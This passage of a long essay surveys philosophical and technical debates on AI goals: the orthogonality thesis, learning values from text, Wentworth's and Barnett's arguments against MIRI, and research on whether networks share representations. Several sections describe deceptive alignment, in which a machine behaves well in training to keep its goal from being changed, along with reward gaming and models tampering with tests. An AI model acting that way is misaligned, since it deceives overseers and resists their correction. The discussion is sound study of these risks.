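The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) reached a similar conclusion without relying on any particular architecture. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, they argued that the usual case for AI as a threat to human survival uses "intelligence" in two senses. The premise that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control seems to need general intelligence, which is the human kind but more of it. The other premise, the orthogonality thesis, seems to need instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching whatever goal one has. They accepted each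 premise in its own sense but denied that the conclusion follows from the two together.

General intelligence includes the ability to step back from a task. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that enjoying the game together matters more than winning, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon thought a machine that could step back like this could also question its goal. If it couldn't, they doubted that it would ever consider anything beyond its task and become a threat.

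Müller and Cannon illustrated this with a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. To be dangerous, the program must be able to think that it could win by bribing its opponent, that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it must apparently never think that some things are more important than winning at Go, or that some goals are better than others. They considered it arbitrary to allow the first group of thoughts and exclude the second.

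Defenders of the orthogonality thesis don't need that line. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Leonard Dung (2024) replied that a superintelligence might have all of these thoughts, and might even excel at writing ethics papers, without caring what it morally ought to do. Bostrom had similarly written in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in the quality of its moral thinking, so far as ethics is a matter of thinking. The mathematician Olle Häggström also concluded that the standard argument survives, in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021).

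To reflect on a goal, a machine has to judge it by some standard. If it only wants to win at Go, it will reject a new goal for the same reason the cube-maker rejected happiness.

Müller and Cannon anticipated this reply. They granted that a machine might see that it has the wrong goal and still lack the motivation to act differently, but they thought this assumption would need its own defence and would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary. The assumption seems better described as an instance of the thesis, since Bostrom's version is about which final goals an agent has, not whether it can think about them.

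Müller and Cannon's best evidence is that people reflect on their goals and revise them. But people have many goals and can judge one by the others, which a machine with a single goal cannot do. Dung added that people don't revise basic drives such as the need for food and oxygen, and a machine's final goal may be more like one of those. Müller and Cannon wrote in closing that they could well be wrong somewhere and that so large a risk was worth investigating.

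### Moral judgement and motivation

Moral philosophers have long argued about whether someone can see what is right and not be motivated to do it. Moral realists think that there are objective moral truths. Strong motivational internalists think that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. If both are right, and a good enough thinker can discover the moral truths, then a superintelligence would discover them and be motivated to act on them. If one of those truths is that it ought to make people happy, understanding this would motivate it to do so. Dung credits this argument to a 2018 work by Häggström.

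In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, about 65% of specialists in metaethics (the study of what morality is) accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, around 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are less likely than others to be internalists, so the true share is probably lower.

The standard objection to internalism is that amoralists seem possible. Imagine a professor of ethics who gives her students excellent advice about honesty but cheats whenever it suits her and feels no guilt. Some psychopaths may be real examples. Strong internalists have to deny that she sincerely judges cheating to be wrong. They may suggest that she uses "wrong" only to report what other people call wrong. But they don't deny that such a woman could exist, or that she could be very clever.

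Dung applies this to machines. If a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, a strong internalist will conclude that it never made a genuine moral judgement. He remarks, "This is not comforting." The machine may predict, plan and persuade just as well without making genuine moral judgements. Many internalists hold the weaker view that moral judgements motivate only those who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither.

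The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that intelligence and moral sensitivity may go together in practice. As Dung reports, Railton cites evidence of cognitive deficits in psychopaths and proposes that learning to respond to a situation's moral features and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other. If so, engineers could not easily remove one ability without damaging the other. Dung answers that a mind can have moral ability without being motivated to act morally. This reply is less convincing here than against Müller and Cannon, because Railton is talking about how minds develop, and a developing mind may not yet have a settled goal to protect. Dung also leaves open whether engineers could train all of a superintelligence's abilities with an arbitrary reward.

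He also considers a historical argument from Scott Aaronson. Very few great scientists supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception, so intelligence seems to have helped the rest see what was wrong. However, many of those who left Germany, including Einstein, were Jewish and didn't need special moral insight to want to leave. The others already had human sympathies for their intelligence to work with.

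Bostrom conceded nearly everything internalists claim when he said that a strong standing desire could override such judgements. A smoker can sincerely judge that he ought to stop, feel some pull to do so, and light another cigarette. Similarly, the nanny might have some motive to take people off the drip and a stronger one to keep their dopamine high. Bostrom added that a superintelligence might be too alien to have anything we would recognise as beliefs and desires, in which case we may learn little about it from a theory of how the two are connected in people.

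Smokers who overcome the desire to smoke by thinking about it usually also want to live longer or to please their families. Intelligence helps them find out what harm smoking does, and these other desires make them care about it. A superintelligence would be better at thinking, but it might also need other desires to overcome a strong one. A moral motive is most likely to matter in a machine whose other desires are weak or conflict with each other, since even a weak motive could then decide what it does.

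### Goals that a machine has to learn

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, the philosopher Steve Petersen (2016) doubted that a superintelligence would already have a definite goal, which most of these replies assume. Even the goal of making paperclips leaves many questions open, such as whether staples count, or whether clips still count in a world where no paper is left. Nobody could program all the answers in advance. Petersen therefore thought that a superintelligence with a goal of any complexity would have to learn what its goal is, and he noted that Bostrom's own proposals for giving machines human values involve learning.

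Petersen proposes that a mind can learn a final goal by seeking coherence. This addresses an apparent dilemma. If the learner has a standard by which it can be wrong, that standard would be its real final goal, and if it has none, it is only swapping one goal for another. Under Petersen's proposal, someone who wants a good life but isn't sure what that involves can try to make her aims fit with one another and with what she believes. This may lead her to new aims, as when Dickens's Scrooge comes to value good cheer above money. This process resembles Loosemore's settling of weak constraints, and Petersen likewise describes balancing many reward signals as a problem of satisfying weighted constraints.

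Coherence alone doesn't make anyone good. Petersen cites Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering in the world as possible. To get from coherence to ethics, Petersen asks what makes someone the same agent over time.

Petersen borrows a case from Sharon Street, who imagined a woman called Hortense who, like a character of Parfit's, is indifferent to what happens to her on future Tuesdays. To save a little money on anaesthetic, Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday. She knows that on the day she will be horrified and try to cancel, so she has to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. From this conflict between her present and future selves, Petersen concludes that a coherent agent must plan on cooperating with its future selves. For software that can copy itself, there may be no sharp line between a future self and a descendant that carries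 on the same goal.

Petersen then applies the same idea to the machine's makers. If the machine designs its successors to pursue its own goals, it must see that its makers designed it to pursue theirs. It would work out why they wanted paperclips and make useful ones. It would also find no sharp line between its makers' goals and everyone else's, so it would look for a goal that fits as well as possible with the goals of all. Petersen thinks such reasoning plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

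The step from successors back to predecessors is the weakest part of the argument. A machine has a reason to make its successors share its goal, because they will then help to achieve it, but that reason doesn't apply to adopting its predecessors' goals. A woman whose parents wanted her to be a dentist can understand exactly why they wanted it and still become a painter. Petersen can answer that his machine is still working out its goal, and that its makers' intentions are some of the best evidence it has. But this evidence matters only if the machine is trying to find out what they intended, and coherence alone doesn't require that.

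Petersen gave only about a 30% chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical. This is reasonable for an argument with so many steps. If six independent steps each had an 82% chance of holding, all six would hold about 30% of the time. He also made an exception for simple goals. Engineers might be able to specify one kind of paperclip exactly, down to its alloy and range of sizes, and the goal of making as many as possible might be enough to get a superintelligence started. He accepted that we would still be in serious trouble in that case.

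Hibbard's 2001 design uses a fixed recogniser, which leaves the machine nothing to work out about its goal, however much it later learns about people. With his 2004 recogniser, what the machine learns can still affect what it pursues, at least until it is powerful enough to manufacture people's agreement.

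## The case that a concept learned early can be made into the goal

Hibbard expected engineers to build the recogniser of happiness first and the superintelligence later. Bensinger's programmers likewise chose a goal for a seed that understood very little. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are built in a different order. Engineers first train a neural network to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. They then train it to act as an assistant, often by asking people to rate its answers and rewarding the kinds that people prefer.

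Before a network is trained with rewards, it has been trained on text that contains the word "happy" millions of times. It has had to predict what a widow says to a friend who tells her she looks well, and what a man writes in his diary after laughing all evening at a party he hated. A network that can tell a smile from happiness will predict such passages better than one that can't. Its makers may therefore not need to build a concept of happiness if they can turn the one it already has into the goal.

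The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that human concepts such as honesty and helpfulness are more likely to shape what an AI system wants if the system learns them before training shapes its goals. Natural selection, by contrast, could not have made our ancestors want to spread their genes, because people had no concept of genetic fitness until recently. This difference weakens the analogy with contraception, since people understood the evolutionary purpose of sex only long after they had acquired their desires. Carlsmith grants that a system can know what honesty is without being moved by it, so he claims only that these concepts are more likely to shape its goals, not that they must.

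### The pointing problem

A machine's makers can use a concept inside it as a goal only if they can refer to that concept. Suppose they want Wentworth's molecular simulation of a group of people to report how many of them are happy. The simulation contains only a list of molecules and their positions, so the makers need a separate rule for calculating the number of happy people from those positions. In the example of the town, they could write U = h because the table had a column for happy people.

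In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth concluded that finding a model that contains human values is comparatively easy, and that the hard part is pointing to them within it. This pointing problem looks more tractable in a neural network that has a single neuron for trees, because a goal could refer to that neuron directly. If happiness were stored as simply, researchers could find it in the trained network and connect it to whatever chooses the machine's actions. Wentworth thought this might work, but he worried that nobody would recognise human values even when looking at them, because nobody knows what kind of mathematical object they are. He suspected that they are not a utility function.

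The makers could also use examples to point to the concept they mean. One reviewer of the post imagined a stranger who doesn't speak your language and who points to one power outlet and then another. You would conclude that he means power outlets, not places to keep a screwdriver away from, even though both readings fit the examples equally well. A network that has learned much the same concepts as people might interpret examples similarly.

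Two examples can be enough if the learner, like Wentworth's babies, already has a short list of candidate concepts. If a trained network already has about 1,000 concepts and each label rules out half of the remaining ones, ten labels will single out one. Another reviewer made this argument in general terms and expected that someone could prove it. Learning from plentiful unlabelled data reduces the number of labels a system needs, but never to zero, and people still have to supply labels that match what they intend.

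The simplest way to locate a concept in a model would be to use its name. The reviewer who mentioned power outlets suggested typing "human values" into a language model and seeing which neurons activate. He doubted that this would work. Even if it did, he thought, a machine that maximised "human values" as people use the phrase in the average YouTube video would produce a lot of showy virtue and do little to improve the world. "Happiness" is a plainer word, but people also use it in advertising, so it might have a similar problem.

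### Wentworth's route to the goal

Wentworth starts with a network that has learned to predict, and he gave a 70% probability that it has a simple representation of human values. Its makers then train it on some kind of feedback about what people want, which is always only a proxy. The network's representation of human values already nearly predicts this feedback, and using it is easier than learning something new. The system may therefore end up using its model of human values as a stand-in for the proxy, whereas the usual worry is that it will adopt the proxy in place of human values.

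But the feedback also contains information about the people who gave it. Suppose raters watch what a machine does and say whether it made someone happy. They are right 95% of the time, and wrong only when a cheerful manner fools them. Even with these mistakes, about 14 labels are enough to pick happiness out of 1,000 ready-made concepts. The concept "whatever these raters would say", however, fits the labels better. If it takes 20 more bits to describe than happiness does, an ideal learner of Solomonoff's kind initially gives it about a millionth as much weight. But it predicts every label, while happiness leaves one in 20 unexplained. Each label therefore favours the rater concept by 0.29 bits on average, so the two have equal weight after about 70 labels.

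In this example, the method works only with between about 14 and 70 labels. Wentworth described a similar window, in which the data is good enough to show that human values are a useful guide but too poor to reveal how the feedback was produced. He admitted that the window might not exist. Companies that train chatbots collect far more than 70 ratings, although describing real raters would also take far more than 20 bits. The most important factor is whether the raters' mistakes have a pattern. If the mistakes were random, no concept could predict them, and happiness would remain the favored concept however many labels the raters gave. For this reason, Wentworth wanted the data to be noisy.

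He thought that most of the objectives people use in training are so far from human values that a little data would reveal the difference. But people might find an objective that worked by trying many and keeping the systems that seemed to do what they wanted. He gave this a 10–20% chance, provided that the predictor had a simple representation of values. Multiplying by the 70% chance of that condition gives 7–14%, and his overall figure was about 10%. He put the long-term chance at perhaps half that.

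Wentworth later narrowed what the 70% covered, so the multiplication is less reliable than it looks. He then gave 85% for the things people care about, including happiness. Multiplying that by the 10–20% gives 8.5–17%, but this holds only if the 10–20% also applies to a machine whose makers want it to pursue happiness alone, which Wentworth did not claim.

He expected trial and error to fail mostly because it favours systems that appear to work. The makers see the machine's behaviour and the reports about it, and they keep the version that impresses them, much as the raters favoured a cheerful manner. The procedure does not detect deception, whether or not the system intends it.

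Wentworth still thought the route had one advantage over some rival methods. If it worked, the machine would pursue a basically correct model of what people value rather than an approximation. This matters when machines design other machines, because a system that tries only to look good to people will design a successor that is better at it, and the fault will grow with each generation. A machine that pursued the right goal would have no reason to build this fault into its successors, though it could still make ordinary mistakes. But its makers would have no sure way to tell which kind of machine they had.

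The reviewer who discussed power outlets thought even 10% was much too high. He thought success with this approach would come from people learning which concepts to point to and noticing when a concept breaks down in unfamiliar conditions. He preferred to start that work at once.

### What the feedback picks out

A reader of the post objected that, besides a concept of human values, a good predictor would have a concept of what people say about values, and probably several, because different groups say different things. Feedback is something people say, so one of these concepts would probably match it better than the concept of values would. Wentworth basically agreed, and said this was why he expected his route to fail even if the natural abstraction hypothesis was true. The reader wondered whether researchers could temporarily remove the concepts of what people say, train the machine, and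 put them back. Neither kind of concept is labelled, however, and he didn't think this was likely to work.

Another reader listed other things that tend to go with human values during training, such as the amount of dopamine in people's brains, the curve of their lips and the number of times someone presses the reward button. Training would narrow the goal to something in this group. He wrote that pursuing that goal with enough effort would produce the equivalent of a universe covered in tiny smiley faces.

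Wentworth partly answered this by arguing that if a machine's goal were only roughly right, the error would be unlikely to come from the concept when many kinds of learner form the same one. As a rough test, he also suggested that a concept is natural in this sense if people can usually work out what someone means by it from a few examples, without a definition. He thought human values obviously pass. Evolutionary fitness may not, because people usually get it wrong until they learn the formal definition. If the test is good, happiness would be easier to specify by example than evolutionary fitness, which is what natural selection selected for.

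The answer doesn't cover a machine that has the right concept of happiness but uses it for another purpose. Suppose that early in training a machine comes to want as many digits of pi as possible. Like the smile-seeker in the town, it makes people happy until nobody can stop it, but it does so during training, to keep its makers from changing its goal. Alignment researchers call this deceptive alignment. A commenter raised the possibility and argued that Wentworth's picture makes it more likely. If the concept of happiness first appears in the machine's model of the world, something has to bring it into the machine's motives. One simple way is for a machine with some other goal to work out that making people happy will help it reach that goal.

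There is some reason to doubt this, because the network may understand what its makers want before it has any long-term aim of its own. Training can then teach it to act directly on that understanding. To produce the lover of pi, training would first have to give the network a separate goal and enough foresight to hide it. But the network may develop that foresight later. Once a system can plan far ahead, almost any long-term goal will lead it to behave well during training, so the rewards no longer favour the original goal over the others. A system that starts with the right goal could still drift away from it. How easily this happens depends on the training method, and we can't tell from the argument alone which goal the system would end up with.

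### Barnett on GPT-4

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), the AI researcher Matthew Barnett asked what the success of language models implied for MIRI's older arguments. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, gave sensible answers to ethical questions and tended to do what people meant. In one of Yudkowsky's older stories, a man wishes for his mother to be out of a burning building, and a wish-granting machine gets her out in a way that kills her. In a 2017 talk, Soares described the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, and said that "as fictional depictions of AI go, this is pretty realistic". Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at such a task.

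He said that GPT-4 could distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an average person, and could do so in words that its users could check. He concluded that specifying human values was easier than MIRI had suggested. Many readers thought his claim was broader, but he did not say that MIRI had expected a superintelligence to misunderstand human values, or that GPT-4 cares about them.

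Barnett's distinction between specifying values and understanding them depends on the machine being open about what it knows. If it knew exactly what people value but lied about it or said nothing, its knowledge would be no use to anyone writing a goal. If it answers honestly, its makers have something like a function that takes a description of an outcome and returns a judgement of how good it is. They could in theory connect this function to a separate machine that pursues whatever scores well. The score would be worth pursuing, though they would still have to get the second machine to pursue it.

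Barnett argued that MIRI had thought both problems were hard. He quoted Soares's remark that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task", and pointed to Soares's talk, which treats learning the right objective and making a machine pursue it as separate tasks. MIRI's writers had often cited the complexity of human values as a reason to expect difficulty. Barnett thought this complexity showed only that a machine must learn values from people, because nobody could write them all down.

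Timing probably explains part of the disagreement. In 2010 someone remarked that controlling the Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English, and Yudkowsky liked the remark enough to want to remember it. If it had been right, a machine able to explain human values would have arrived too late to help. Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky hadn't predicted language ability at the level of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, and that this had changed some of their views about AI. A later reviewer of Barnett's article thought the important development was that a system much weaker than a superintelligence could now work out a fair part of what people value. In the reviewer's view, everyone had already known that a superintelligence could do this, but it might kill them first.

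### MIRI's replies

Yudkowsky answered that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He said the hard part was getting something into a machine's preferences, and that the complexity of human values made this harder because there was more to get in. He wrote that a model that predicts human judgements helps only as smooth ball bearings would help someone building a perpetual motion machine. Barnett replied that he had taken care not to make the claim Yudkowsky was answering.

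Another participant tried to restate the dispute in terms that both might accept, and Barnett thought the result reasonably accurate. If human values are complex, a goal that includes them needs a long description, and is unlikely to arise by chance. But the description is short if a program can contain the instruction "ask GPT what is good". One critic answered that "ring a random telephone number and ask whoever answers" is short too, and nobody thinks this would solve the problem. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the stranger would know nothing of the plan and could not follow a million decisions a day, whereas a language model could be part of the machine that makes them.

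A more technical reply was that better models of the world make every goal easier to describe, including the wrong ones. Suppose it takes 50 bits to describe happiness using a weak model and 45 bits to describe the raters' approval, and a better model reduces these to 10 and 5. The gap is still 5 bits, so a learner that halves a goal's weight for each bit still favours approval by 32 to 1. For Barnett's observation to make alignment easier in this sense, language models would have to make the right goal easier to describe relative to its rivals. The same critic thought the success of language models might have done this for one goal, accurate prediction, but that is not human welfare either.

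Soares said he had never considered choosing something worth pursuing to be more than a fifth of the problem. Even within that fifth, he thought Barnett was looking at the easy cases. GPT-4 could say what to do if Alice is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. But a superintelligence needs a goal that remains good even when pursued with all its power, and he didn't think anyone could extract one from answers to such dilemmas. He thought it might be possible to define the goal indirectly, as whatever careful people would conclude was worth pursuing. But he warned against relying on a language model's representation of those people instead, since small flaws in how it represents their reasoning could lead to very different conclusions.

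Barnett had asked for predictions, and Soares offered one about models trained only on text written before 1990, or on text without any writing by the people who worry about superintelligent machines. He did not expect the next generation of these models to invent an indirect method of this kind when asked what such machines should do. This would test original thought about the problem, and Soares conceded that it bore only loosely on whether a model knows what is worth pursuing.

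Bensinger repeated his argument from 2013 that events correct a machine's false beliefs but not its bad values. A reader objected that training corrects whatever its designers choose to correct. If half the examples reward good conduct, bad conduct lowers the system's reward as much as a false belief about chemistry does. A system that learns never to lie will also lose reward if it refuses to lie to Nazis looking for refugees, so the corrections become finer as training goes on. Bensinger answered with a machine that engineers train to produce diamonds. If it wants digits of pi and believes that producing diamonds will help it get them, it will produce the diamonds and earn every reward. The reader is right that training can shape a machine's conduct in great detail, but the machine in Bensinger's example behaves perfectly throughout training, so there is nothing to correct.

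He also said that people had misread the story of the broom, which MIRI used as a toy problem to show that nobody could write down even a simple mathematical description of a powerful agent that fills a cauldron and stops. GPT-4 may carry out a similar request without providing any such description. But another participant recalled MIRI saying repeatedly that we didn't know how to give a general AI a small everyday task without its trying to take over the world, and he thought GPT-4 was general enough to count. The talk and the articles support both readings. Barnett has a good case that MIRI presented choosing the objective as a serious difficulty in itself, but the problem MIRI described of getting from a system that judges well to one that wants the right things remains.

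### Ordinary judgement and idealised judgement

Some of the dispute came from an ambiguity in the phrase "human values". Barnett and most of the commenters meant what people say when asked what they value or what they would do in various situations. The MIRI writers often meant something closer to what Yudkowsky called coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Anyone can get ordinary judgements by asking GPT-4 or a neighbour, but idealised judgements might require new moral ideas, which could be as hard to produce as original work in science.

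The drug in the water supply shows how much people's present judgments can differ from those they would reach after long reflection. Most people today would refuse the drug, and a language model can report this accurately. But no text records whether they would still refuse it after a thousand years of honest argument between hedonists and their critics, because that argument has not happened yet.

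Barnett accepted that the full version of Yudkowsky's project needed idealised values. But Yudkowsky had advised people to build a more limited machine first, one that carries out particular tasks such as curing cancer without harming the patients. The Arbital page on such machines said that this might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". So MIRI had expected trouble in conveying what people want even for limited tasks, and Barnett thought GPT-4 was substantial progress on that problem. Yudkowsky had also written elsewhere that when he called alignment difficult, he meant getting a machine to do something useful without killing everyone, not matching exact human values. This supports Barnett's view that ordinary judgement is a fair standard, since it is enough to know that killing everyone is bad.

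A language model that judges happiness as well as an average person may still not be a good enough guide for a machine that searches hard. A powerful planner that scored its plans by the model's judgements would favour plans the model wrongly rates as wonderful, just as a machine built to maximise smiles would favour whatever a faulty recogniser miscounts as a smile. An average person would make mistakes in the model's place too, and nobody has proposed making an average person's snap judgements a superintelligence's only goal.

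A year later Barnett said he had been careless with his wording, and restated his main idea as a claim about conduct. Around 2015, he wrote, people who worried about AI commonly expected a general AI to follow a fixed goal rigidly and to extremes, whereas language models usually carry out instructions as their users intend. The restated claim avoids much of the quarrel about what MIRI had meant, but it rests on systems that had little power to do anything extreme. Newer models also provide exceptions, such as passing a programming test by tampering with it, so his claim depends heavily on the word "usually".

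### Motives that need not be exactly right

Most of these arguments assume that a machine will try as hard as it can to bring about some particular future. Carlsmith accepts that such a machine would be dangerous unless its goal were exactly right, and he doubts that present methods could achieve that. He therefore proposes building a system that instead follows instructions and refuses to do certain things, such as deceiving its users or taking control from them. It would treat these refusals as rules about its own actions, without weighing them against the good that breaking them might do.

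If a town asks such a machine to make its people happier, the machine only has to recognise that putting a drug in the water without asking is forbidden. Many different ideas of happiness lead to that conclusion, so it doesn't have to know whether drugged contentment is real happiness. The concept behind the refusal could even be rather unlike a human one. Carlsmith compares this with image classifiers, which are reliable enough for practical use even though they can fail on doctored pictures that wouldn't fool a person. A classifier can sort photographs of cats without agreeing with people about every possible image, and people disagree about some images themselves.

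Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote this, also thinks that pessimists use evidence unevenly. They take a chatbot's threats to its users as a sign that alignment is hard, but they don't take the rarity of such threats as a sign that it is easy. He thinks good behavior should count as evidence too, including good behavior in situations that differ at least somewhat from the training examples. He finds this evidence encouraging for systems of moderate ability, which could then help people make later systems safe.

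The refusals have to hold when the machine could do great harm, and its makers can't safely create many such situations for practice. If a machine refuses 99.999% of its dangerous opportunities and its copies meet a million, they will still take about ten. A machine with any long-term aim may also look for a plan that its rules happen to allow, as Hibbard's machine did in Soares's series of fixes. Carlsmith concedes this, and also that strange motives make it harder to foresee how a system will apply its rules in new situations. He thinks that relying on systems smarter than people to refuse power would be extremely dangerous if their drives were alien. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that it could work, but shares their alarm at having to try.

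His proposal reduces how much the machine has to get right, but gives up part of what Hibbard wanted. A machine that follows instructions safely will make people happy only if somebody asks it to. Its users have to decide what happiness is and who should have it, and they may decide badly.

### Selecting a character

In 2026 Anthropic, which develops Claude, offered an account of how a concept learned from text could come to guide action. A network that predicts text has to predict the words of many different people, real and fictional, so it learns to write as a nurse, a swindler or a bored teenager would. On this account, training the network as an assistant mainly selects and refines one of these characters. If the selected character is kind and honest, it also has the other traits that the text conveys about such people. A kind person wants others to be happy and doesn't confuse this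 with making them smile, so nobody would have to find the concept of happiness inside the network and attach a goal to it.

Selection of this kind might work as follows. Suppose a network starts out twice as likely to write as a flatterer as to write as an honest friend. Both characters answer questions about cooking or tax in the same way, so rewarding those answers leaves the odds at 2 to 1 in favour of the flatterer. They differ when a user shows the assistant a bad business plan, which the friend criticises nine times out of ten and the flatterer once in ten. If the raters reward criticism, each such case multiplies the friend's odds by nine. After two cases the odds are 81 to 2 in favour of the friend, a probability of about 98%. If the raters reward praise instead, the same two cases reduce the friend's probability to about 0.6%.

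A few well-chosen training cases can lead a model to adopt a whole character, whereas Hibbard's recogniser would have needed examples of everything. A few bad cases can also lead it to adopt the wrong character. But some characters differ only in cases that no rater can arrange. Stories contain many swindlers who are charming for years and machines that behave well until they have power. Each of these characters would earn the same rewards as an honest friend until the opportunity came. The account gives a reason to expect a decent character if such characters are common in the text and deceivers are rare, but nobody can estimate that proportion from the training data with much confidence.

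A deeper objection is that the system may be more than the character. The same network can write as the honest friend or as the swindler, and training adjusts the network. Long training on difficult tasks, with rewards only for success, could build habits of planning that don't belong to any character. An actor who has played a doctor for ten years may give excellent advice on stage, but the audience learns little from it about what he will do after the play. Defenders can reply that a network has shown no sign of anything beyond its characters, since everything it writes is in some character's voice. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because its makers trained it to write in a voice.

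### Legg's later proposal

In interviews since 2023, Legg has proposed a way to use the deep abstractions he wrote about in 2008. A system would need a good model of the world, a good understanding of ethics and reliable reasoning. Before acting, it would predict the results of each option and judge them explicitly by ethical principles that people had given it. He compares this to a person stopping to think about a hard moral choice instead of following their first impulse.

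Before it touched the water supply, the machine in the town would then write out that people on the drug had not agreed to it and that most of them would object. Its understanding of happiness would be a step in the reasoning behind every decision, where its makers could read it. The proposal also suits language models, because they learn ethical ideas from text early and can already reason at length in words. On this view, a system that reasons better should also be better at finding the flaws in a tempting plan, so its conduct would improve with its ability.

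People would still have to choose the principles, and careful reasoning from rival theories of well-being would still lead to different conclusions about the drug. Legg has treated this choice as more a matter for society than for engineers, much as Hibbard left the details of his machine to politics.

The more serious difficulty is getting the machine to act on its ethical reasoning. The cook in the care home could write a faultless essay on what the residents need and still serve them thin soup, because something else motivates her. Training has to give Legg's machine some part that acts on the ethical verdict even when another plan would earn more reward. Reading the machine's reasoning helps only if that reasoning led to the action. If the makers reward the machine for writing ethical reasons, they may improve the writing without changing the actions. If they reward only the actions,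 the written reasons will stay more informative, but nothing in the training will directly favour a machine that acts on them.

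## Evidence on how reliably trained models hold these concepts

Careful reasoning from a faulty idea of happiness leads to faulty plans, so Legg's proposal depends on the machine having the right concepts. Nobody can test a superintelligence for this, but researchers have tested existing neural networks by comparing them with one another, looking for concepts of emotion inside a language model, and measuring what happens when a program searches for whatever a network scores most highly.

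### Do different networks form the same concepts?

If capable learners converge on much the same abstractions, as Legg and Wentworth expect, then networks trained in different ways should become more alike as they improve. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is happening. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. Pictures and sentences are like the shadows, and a network that gets better at modelling either has to learn more about the world that produces both.

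A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called its representation. Huh and colleagues compared networks by checking which inputs each one represents similarly, because the seventh number in one network's list may have nothing to do with the seventh in another's. They gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. For each picture, they found its nearest neighbours, the other pictures that the vision model represented most similarly. They then counted how many of those pictures' captions were also nearest neighbours of the original picture's caption in the language model. If a wedding photograph has ten nearest neighbours in each network and three match, it scores 0.3.

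Language models that were better at predicting text matched the vision models more closely, although they had learned only from text. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on many tasks resembled one another more than the weak ones did. Both results are what we would expect if Legg's argument is right. Huh and colleagues suggested that few representations work well for many tasks at once, so a network that learns more tasks has fewer to choose from.

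They also pointed out that different senses carry different information. Touch conveys an object's shape but not its colour, so a network that learned only from touch could never fully match one that learned from pictures. Likewise, networks that learn from photographs of faces might all converge on the outward signs of happiness rather than the feeling.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some of the measured convergence came from network size. Larger networks represent each input with a longer list of numbers, and on some measures longer lists look more alike by chance when the test has only about a thousand inputs. Larger networks also have more layers, or stages of processing, and researchers usually report the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of the other. Two networks with 24 and 32 layers give 768 chances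 of finding a good match.

Gröger and colleagues estimated the effect of chance by shuffling the captions so they no longer matched their pictures, then measuring again. Suppose the real pairs score 0.30 and shuffled pairs rarely score above 0.20. The corrected score is then (0.30 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.125.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. One common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares all the similarities among the inputs at once. Its correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for a measure of shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. More capable language models matched the vision models better on which inputs are close together, but not on how close they are. Two networks might both place contentment next to calm and relief, yet differ in how far they place it from drugged bliss. The position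 of a classifier's boundary may well depend on such distances.

The correlation of 0.85 measures how steadily the overlap between the networks' neighbours rises with ability, not how large that overlap is. It could be just as high if the overlap rose only from 2% to 5%. With 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours each, unrelated networks would share about 1% by chance.

The correction is in dispute. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, showed that it can remove a trend when applied to the best match over all layers. For one family of language models, it changed the correlation between model size and similarity from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared the middle or last layers instead, the corrected trend kept its original direction. They concluded that convergence in overall structure is still an open question.

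Shi and colleagues also examined a finding by Koepke and colleagues that the overlap between neighbours collapses when the test includes many more inputs. Suppose two wine tasters each choose the ten wines most like a claret. Out of 200 wines, they may choose mostly the same ones. Out of 200,000, hundreds will be almost identical to the claret, so the tasters may choose different ones even if they agree about everything most drinkers would notice. In several tests, the overlap stayed fairly stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the number of inputs. The networks may therefore still agree despite the collapse, but they seem to agree better on coarse distinctions than on fine ones. That may be enough to tell a wedding from a funeral, but a machine that searches a trillion designs for the happiest one depends on much finer distinctions.

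*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that two representations may match on one set of inputs and differ on others. Two models that represent Wikipedia pictures in the same way may therefore still represent molecular smiley faces differently.

Some of the similarity may not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Untrained networks, whose parameters were still random, scored 0.864 on CKA, while trained networks scored 0.612. Gröger and colleagues found that CKA scores are inflated, so these figures are hard to interpret, but they suggest that networks with similar designs are alike even before training. The trained models were also most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed, so models can represent a problem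 similarly and still get it wrong.

By contrast, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says there is no consensus about what the networks converge on. They may converge on a human view of the world, because they all learn from photographs people chose to take and text people chose to write. This would support Legg's conclusion in practice, since any machine that learned from the same material would probably pick up many human concepts. It would be much weaker support for his claim that intelligence itself requires such concepts.

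### Happiness inside a language model

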